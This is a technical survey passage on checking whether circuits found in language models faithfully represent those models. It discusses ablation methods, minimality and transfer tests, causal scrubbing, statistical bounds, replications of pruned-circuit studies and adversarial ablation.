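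In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran the random control on four circuits found by hand. Ablating each one did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. Oddly, on IOI and greater-than, replacing every part of the model with its value on the corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

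A low $D$ is ambiguous, because backup parts can make a real circuit look unnecessary, as GPT-2 Small's backup name movers do. To find these heads, Wang and colleagues ablated the regular name movers, looked for heads that had started to affect the output directly, and chose the eight strongest. Before the ablation, four of these resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model can compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, but did not test this.

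The remainder may therefore succeed because the circuit lacks a route that the model normally uses, or because ablation activated one that it doesn't. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can help to tell these cases apart:

1. Store all head outputs on the clean prompt and on a corrupted one.
2. Run the clean prompt with the circuit's last heads set to their corrupted values and every other head frozen at its clean value.
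3. Recompute only the MLP blocks and the normalisation, then measure the logit difference.

The backup heads can't respond because they are frozen. A large drop therefore means that the circuit's last heads normally deliver the answer, so if the rest of the network still works without the circuit, it probably relies on backups. If the drop is small, the mask has probably missed an active route. The exact size of the drop deserves some caution because freezing creates combinations of values that no real prompt produces.

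### Minimality: remove each kept part

For every part $e$ in the circuit, measure how much its removal changes the score $s$ on a typical prompt:

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C)-s(C\setminus\{e\})\,\big|.$$

Removing almost any edge changes the score a little, so the test needs a threshold. To set it, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges, and record the change in score. They repeat this thousands of times to measure how much removing an edge that presumably does nothing can change the score. They consider an edge of the original circuit unnecessary if removing it does not have a clearly larger effect than most of these removals. With many edges, some will look unnecessary by chance, so they divide the significance level by the number of edges tested. For 329 edges, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.00015 for each.

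Shi and colleagues used the test to find superfluous edges in the manual circuits for IOI and greater-than. By removing the weakest edges first, they could drop about 20% of the IOI circuit and about half of the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. On IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, and they cite the heads that work against the answer as an example of the complexity behind this. The docstring circuit passed, although it also had a few superfluous edges. It comes from a toy model in which the random edges had almost no effect, so even a tiny effect was enough to pass.

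Testing parts by removing them individually can mislead when one part can replace another. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well on IOI after losing any single MLP block except the first, but could not do the task after losing all the later blocks. Weak parts should therefore be removed one at a time, with the others retested after each removal. To test a suspected backup, it's better to ablate the rest of its group first. Even if every part of a circuit proves necessary when removed alone, the circuit is only locally minimal, because it may still be possible to remove several parts together.

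### Transfer: change the conditions

A circuit that describes a mechanism should keep matching the model when the wording, the ablation or the task changes. Seth and colleagues compare the circuit's score on altered prompts, $y_C^{(c)}$, with its score on the original ones, $y_C^{(0)}$, and its faithfulness on a related task with that on the original task:

$$r_c=\frac{y_C^{(c)}}{y_C^{(0)}},\qquad T=\frac{F_{\text{target}}}{F_{\text{source}}}.$$

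They say that $r_c$ should stay near 1 when the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged, such as adding a distracting sentence, but this is a poor standard if the model itself gets worse. Wang and colleagues used their account of IOI to write harder prompts, adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" again before the one in which John gives something away. The answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, which should disrupt a mechanism that relies on detecting the duplicate. GPT-2 Small's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23% of the sentences, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the wrong name scored higher in only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

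A faithful circuit should have an $r_c$ of about 0.35 on these prompts, because the model does. A circuit whose $r_c$ stayed at 1 would solve the task better than the model. Inputs on which the model fails are especially useful for testing circuits trained on correct answers, since that training did not reward them for reproducing the model's mistakes. The ratio $T$ can also mislead, because a circuit with $F=0.3$ on both tasks gets a perfect 1. It is safer to report both values of $F$.

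The easiest transfer test is to change the ablation. A circuit trained with interchange ablation should still work reasonably well under mean ablation, with the means taken over the same kind of prompt. Failure under zero ablation is less serious, since the circuit may lack only information that is the same for every prompt.

Arora and colleagues tested transfer between tasks in Llama 3.1 8B by ranking components on one task and using that ranking to build circuits for another. Rankings transferred well among subtraction, addition and a task about months, and the same two heads in layers 15 and 16 scored highly on all three. This suggests that the tasks share components for arithmetic, but general-purpose components would also transfer, so this test also needs an unrelated task for comparison.

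### Networks whose circuit is known

None of these tests can prove that a mask includes the whole circuit, because nobody knows the full circuit for a natural task. The circuit in a compiled network is known, and Edge Pruning recovered both of the Tracr circuits it was tried on. This kind of test checks the method and its code rather than any particular circuit. Compiled networks follow short programs and may lack the backups and shared neurons that make trained models difficult, so success on compiled networks is a minimum requirement.

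A harder test uses a trained network in which the heads to be found are known in advance. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) took a small transformer that read a label from fixed positions and fine-tuned only three of its 16 heads to read it from new positions. The task was to identify these three heads by patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. In the easier versions, choosing the heads whose activations had changed most was enough to find all three. Asiaee then added three decoy heads, whose activations changed strongly but had little effect on the output. With the decoys, the average overlap with the true set fell to 0.48 for this simple rule, compared with 0.80 for a greedy search that used patching.

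The easy versions could not have shown that the simple rule was unreliable. Even in an easy version, the best three heads recovered only 71% of the improvement from fine-tuning, because the patch did not cover all the changed weights. A score below 100% can therefore result from the limits of the intervention rather than a poor choice of parts. Asiaee did not test trained masks, but the design would suit them. Finding planted heads among decoys is a more realistic test than recovering a compiled program, though the researcher still decides which difficulties to include.

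### Causal scrubbing: test what the parts carry

A mask says which parts to keep but not what they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation that assigns a meaning to each part. In one of its examples, a network receives three numbers and should report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation says that node A represents whether the first number is greater than 3. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the answer to that is the same, so swapping A's value between them should not matter. The procedure makes as many such swaps as the explanation allows:

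1. Choose a reference input and start at the output.
2. For each important part feeding the current node, pick a random input on which the part's supposed meaning has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant parts feeding that node, use their values on another random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important part, with its newly picked input as the reference, until reaching the network's inputs.
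5. Average the behaviour over many runs and compare it with the intact network's.

A large drop shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran a test on IOI that resembles one step of this procedure. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences that had different names in the same order, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. An explanation in which these heads carry only the position of the repeated name would therefore lose 31% of the logit difference, because the heads also carry information about the name itself. Position matters more, since keeping the name and reversing the position lowered the logit difference to −0.99.

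Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance and to a two-layer language model that continues repeated text. To use it on a learned circuit, a researcher must first interpret the circuit's parts. If the only claim is that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant, scrubbing reduces to a form of resample ablation. Some wrong explanations will pass, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because the procedure checks only whether a part treats inputs alike when its proposed interpretation implies it should.

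### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

In addition to the minimality test, Shi and colleagues propose two strict tests. For equivalence, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's on one prompt. The hypothesis is

$$\big|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\big|<0.1,$$

so the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. For independence, the score of the model without the circuit should have no statistical relation to the full model's score across prompts. Shi and colleagues measure the relation, then shuffle the prompts many times to see how strong it would be by chance.

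| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

In the induction task, the model continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, while the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small.

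The equivalence test fails a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but passes one that scores 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest. The independence test would pass a remainder whose logit difference was 3.0 on every prompt, even though it still chose the right name each time. Passing any of the three tests means only that the data did not rule the property out, and passing is easier with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

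The more flexible sufficiency test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude that it beats more than 90% of such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with up to about 30% of the edges. So the published circuits are far better than chance, even though most fail the strict tests. Beating random circuits of the same size is weak evidence for a learned mask, so it is more informative to increase their size until the mask no longer beats them.

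### Guarantees for the scores

All these scores are averages over a sample of prompts, and researchers often look at the results while a test is running. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error bounds that remain valid when they do. The first step is to state which prompts and interventions the claim covers and to choose a score between 0 and 1. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the measured average is within

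$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this takes 738 tests. The formula doesn't allow someone to check repeatedly and stop when the result looks good.

Asiaee's preferred bounds remain valid whenever the researcher decides to stop. They test each possible average $m$ with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and, after each result $B_t$, multiplies it by $1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)$, where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the capital reaches 20.

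On IOI, the method needed 102 tests to certify, at 95% confidence, that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, and 357 tests to certify at least 95%. A simpler bound that also allows stopping at any time needed 1,875 tests to certify the 90% level. Three name mover heads alone reached the 90% level after 110 tests.

The last result doesn't mean that three heads are enough for IOI. Asiaee copied the heads' clean outputs into a run on the corrupted prompt, and a name mover's clean output already contains the answer that earlier heads helped compute. In the sufficiency test above, by contrast, the name movers would receive corrupted inputs. Asiaee also clips each score to between 0 and 1, so the circuit that scored 5.0 in the earlier example would count as perfect. To certify a match with the model, one could use a bounded score that also penalises values above 1, such as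 $1-\min(1,|1-F|)$ for each prompt.

The guarantee covers only the stated interventions. In an image classifier for handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of 512 hidden units and swapped some of their values between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also acknowledges that a precise estimate cannot show that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

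Researchers can compare two learned circuits more precisely by running both on the same prompts and interventions, because the difference between their scores usually varies less than the separate scores. A researcher who picks the best of several masks also needs to account for that selection, either by using wider confidence intervals or by scoring the chosen mask on fresh prompts. For 20 masks and 95% confidence overall, each mask needs a 99.75% interval.

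## How a small, accurate circuit can misrepresent the model

A mask can reach a low loss by keeping parts that the model does not rely on. Training the mask determines which parts are ablated as well as which are kept, and ablating certain combinations of parts can produce the right answer through a computation that the intact model does not use.

### Parts that cancel

Suppose five parts of a model add 4, −3, 2, −2 and 1 to the logit difference, for a total of 2. Under zero ablation, a circuit containing only the third part also scores 2, because the other four add up to zero. This circuit matches the model's logit difference exactly with a fifth of its parts. It also passes the complement test, since the model without it scores 0.

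Yet the first part clearly matters. Removing it alone from the full model lowers the score to −2, so the wrong answer wins.

Restoring only the first of the four ablated parts raises the score from 2 to 6, and restoring only the second and fourth lowers it to −3, so these parts do affect the score. Of the 16 possible combinations of restored parts, only two give a score of exactly 2: none (the circuit) and all four (the full model). A standard faithfulness test compares only these two cases.

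Other subsets also add up to 2, such as the first and fourth parts, or the first, second and fifth. With only five parts, the numbers have to be contrived for this to happen, but GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges, and gradient descent searches for combinations that work.

### History: masks on networks with random weights

A mask can make an untrained network perform well above chance, which led Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) to conclude in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that masking is itself a kind of training. They trained small image classifiers and identified the weights that ended up large without changing sign. They then returned those weights to their random starting values and set the rest to zero. The resulting untrained network recognised 80% of handwritten digits, where chance is 10%. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to 86%. On CIFAR-10,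 a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two versions reached 24% and 41%.

Training the mask by gradient descent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.4%. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, then gave every weight a trainable score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. In a large network with random weights, they found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a smaller standard network trained normally on the ImageNet photographs. The subnetwork had fewer weights than ResNet-34.

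The intuition is that, with enough subnetworks to choose from, at least one will probably work by chance. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of working well, the probability that none of $S$ subnetworks works is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Masks with fewer switches allow fewer subnetworks, but even training a mask over nodes can find solutions that the model doesn't use.

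### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

Drori's 2026 replication of the work by Gao and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence. Drori trained weight-sparse transformers on simple children's stories and pruned them to three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a clause about one named person;
- choosing "him" or "her" after "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun refers to the first name;
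- ending a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The main findings mostly held up. At the same loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one, a node tracked the gender of the first name and lowered the logit of "him" when the name was female.

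Drori then compared the circuits with the unpruned models. The first test used a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A mask that kept only about 30 nodes gave the target word a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a circuit of 30 nodes is still small enough to draw and explain. So few nodes were presumably enough because the model already represents the gender of names, and the mask only had to connect it to the wrong words.

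One circuit for the real pronoun task lacked the attention pattern that the model uses. In the full model, the circuit's only attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The mask removed every query and key node, so the head in the circuit attended equally to all words. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words.

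Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In both cases, an explanation based on the node's values in the circuit would be wrong about the full model.

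The last test used new prompts. Drori trained the masks for the "him" or "her" task only on sentences whose two names differed in gender. Such data fits both a rule that matches the gender of the first name and a rule that chooses the opposite gender to the second. For "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model was right 89% of the time with names of different genders and 81% with names of the same gender, so it must largely use the first rule.

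Drori trained 100 masks that differed only in their starting values and the order of the data, and 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits put almost all the probability on the wrong pronoun when the genders matched, so they had kept only the second rule. The model may use that rule as a minor cue, which would explain its lower accuracy on these prompts. But a circuit that contains only the second rule describes the model poorly, and the training loss did not reveal this.

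### Zero ablation and normalisation

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. Drori now suspects mean ablation would have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The failures above therefore don't directly apply to the published circuits of Gao and colleagues.

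Normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, gave the masks another shortcut. Pruning removes most of what the components write to the final vector, from which the model computes its logits. The vector shrinks, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Suppose that many nodes in the full model each contribute a little to the right answer. If a circuit keeps a few of them and its final vector is a tenth as long, the rescaling makes their contribution ten times as large, so these few nodes can affect the answer as much as many nodes did in the full model.

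To prevent this, Drori recorded the scaling factors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger at the same loss, which confirms that the shortcut mattered. On new prompts with names of the same gender, freezing the factors improved the circuits from the larger of two models but worsened those from the smaller one. For each model and task, all 100 masks shared one set of tuned training settings, so luck in choosing those settings may explain the difference.

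### Limits and replies

The replication covers three simple tasks in small models, and Drori did not find a satisfactory measure of faithfulness. Drori tried listing the nodes whose removal hurt the full model most, say the top 20, and counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on almost all inputs and seemed uninterpretable. Drori suspects that these nodes merely keep later values in their normal range. The results also apply to pruning, not to training with sparse weights. They also don't show that all such circuits are misleading, since Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict errors of the unpruned model.

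One reader objected to the comparison with random networks, arguing that studying a screw can still reveal its purpose even though a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal would eventually find a usable one. The objection is partly right, because a trained network does contain mechanisms learned in training. But a search that rewards only low loss can't distinguish those mechanisms from circuits that achieve low loss by chance.

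Another reply came from a researcher in parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into simple parts, who had seen similar results and blamed cancellation. In a large enough graph, ablating important nodes whose effects cancel can produce almost any output with very few nodes left. The researcher proposed ablating random or adversarial subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once.

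### Random and adversarial ablation

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. These matrices are the candidate parts. A second network estimates the importance $g$ of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. The model then runs with each part multiplied by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

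A part with $g=1$ is always fully on, while a part with $g=0$ can take any value between off and on, and the output should not change. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) drew $r$ at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that uses gradient ascent to find the values of $r$ that do the most damage.

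Bushnaq and colleagues split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active parts. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They trained new importances for this one prediction in three ways. The table gives the probability of "her" when the other parts are off, when they are on to random degrees, and when an adversary sets them.

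| Other parts in training | Parts kept | "Her", others off | "Her", random | "Her", adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is much more confident than the model, which is itself a warning sign. Still, its two pathways correspond closely to the strongest pathways in the 150-part circuit. One carries the gender of "princess" forward, and the other predicts a pronoun from the verb "lost". But the six-part circuit leaves out the parts that suppress other continuations, which it doesn't need once the parts that promote those continuations are off.

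In a second example, the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing the layer 1 attention outputs that the circuit uses at the last token lowers the full model's probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the pruned circuit leaves the probability near 1 when all other parts are off. When an adversary sets the other parts, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's result, so turning those parts off had hidden the layer's importance.

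In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that these results cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. They did not test masks over heads or edges, or interchange ablation, so the doubt is reasonable but unconfirmed in those cases.

A researcher can apply the random version to any finished circuit by restoring random subsets of the ablated parts and measuring the divergence from the full model for each draw. Averaging the scores before measuring divergence can hide large differences between draws. In the five-part example, the scores over all 16 restorations average exactly 2 but range from −3 to 7. Random draws can also miss rare but damaging combinations, as in the 14-part circuit. Neither version detects a redundant mechanism outside the circuit, so the complement test is still necessary.

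### Restricting the adversary

An unrestricted adversary can also break a good circuit. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each shift the score by 0.01, up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps only the parts with negative shifts, about 500 of them, lowers the score by about 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choice for every prompt in a batch. The small shifts have different signs on different prompts, so a choice tuned to one prompt would typically shift the score on another by only about 0.2. The adversary can still expose a systematic flaw, such as two large parts that always cancel. The princess example has only one prompt, so this restriction can't have helped there. The main limit on the adversary in that example was having only four steps, so part of the fall to 0.0005 may come from the adversary exploiting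 noise.

The paper's decomposition fails when the adversarial search runs longer. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, but 25 after 160. The paper gives no firm rule for how much robustness to require, and suggests considering which ablations someone would realistically perform.

The choice affects the circuit's size. In the five-part example, if the right answer only has to stay ahead, keeping the first and third parts is enough, because they add 6 and the adversary can subtract at most 5. If the score must stay within 1 of the model's, only the fifth part can be removed. Robust circuits can also be hard to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 parts for one word in one sentence, and they traced only the strongest pathways. A reader of their post also worried that the method relies on parts that matter on few tokens, while some of the most important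 mechanisms may be active on many.

### Several circuits for one task

Two masks can reach the same loss while keeping different parts of the model, and this is not always a fault. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds a penalty to DiscoGP for reusing edges from earlier runs. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100% accurate when all other edges were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. Even without the penalty, 20 runs from random starts produced circuits of typically about 990 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits.

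The paper argues that the model uses many such circuits side by side in normal operation. In its theoretical explanation, a model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges, so very different subsets of edges can have nearly the same total. The third part alone, or the first and fourth, could imitate the five-part model in the same way. The argument explains why many accurate circuits exist, but it does not establish whether the model uses each of them.

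The smallest IOI circuit in the paper may misrepresent how the model does the task. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Yet Wang and colleagues found that this head normally works against the right answer by lowering the logit of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's query or key, so it can't select a name. It probably attends to all words about equally and lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. This would solve the task, but in a way that has little to do with the head's normal role.

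The choice of loss explains part of the variation. On IOI, the lowest overlap between two Edge Pruning circuits was 0.34 when the loss was KL divergence from the full model, and 0.06 when the loss covered only the task answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* attributes the greater consistency with KL divergence to edges that affect the model's output for the rest of the vocabulary. But matching the whole output also rules out circuits that only get the answer right.

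Bayat Makou and colleagues found a more benign kind of variation among their interchangeable ACDC circuits for copying. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39. Yet edges that appeared for only one set of words helped almost as much on the other sets. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two mechanisms. This evidence comes from greedy search, and circuits found by training masks may vary differently.

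They also describe how an evaluation can hide such variation by keeping all outgoing edges of every node in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones. This restores many connections that the search had removed. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five sets by 85 percentage points.

Some variation reflects real differences between prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can use different mechanisms for variants of one task, and that a single circuit merges them. It proposes grouping prompts by the computation they trigger before searching for circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related instability, in which replacing examples with equivalent ones changes the circuit. It seeks to guarantee that the circuit will stay the same.

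Even perfect data would not always show whether a circuit represents the model correctly. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found that many different circuits made no errors, and that a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

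Whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on which components researchers compare and how they break ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense and a sparse transformer that predict steps in formal proofs. The overlap was low for groups of connections but much higher for the top ten attention heads. Much of the overlap in heads came from a fixed rule for breaking ties, and it fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

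The most useful test is whether the circuits' outputs match one another and the model's on prompts where they could differ. The copying circuits largely passed, so their differing edges matter little. Drori's pronoun circuits failed, so at least some of them misrepresent the model. If several circuits pass, a researcher can claim that they have found a sufficient mechanism, but not that it is the only one.

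### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is more accurate or confident than the model | Compare their probabilities and mistakes prompt by prompt | Train on KL divergence from the full model |
| Very few parts give a very low loss | Train a mask on a nonsense version of the task, and on a model with random weights | Use units with fewer switches, and mean or interchange ablation instead of zero |
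| Removing a part outside the circuit breaks the full model | Restore random subsets of the ablated parts and measure each draw | Train with random ablation, or with an adversary that makes one choice per batch |
| A kept node has different values in the circuit and in the model | Compare values and attention patterns on the same prompts | Interpret the node from its values in the full model, and look for missing inputs |
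| The final vector is much shorter in the circuit | Use the full model's scaling factors | Train with those factors, then test again on new prompts |
| Repeated runs disagree on new prompts | Write prompts on which the possible rules give different answers | Add such prompts to the training set and hold others back for testing |
| Repeated runs keep different edges but behave alike | Test each circuit on the other runs' data, with only its own edges | Keep the edges that most runs share, and test that set as a circuit |
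| Different wordings give different circuits | Test each circuit on the other wordings | Group the prompts and train a mask for each group |
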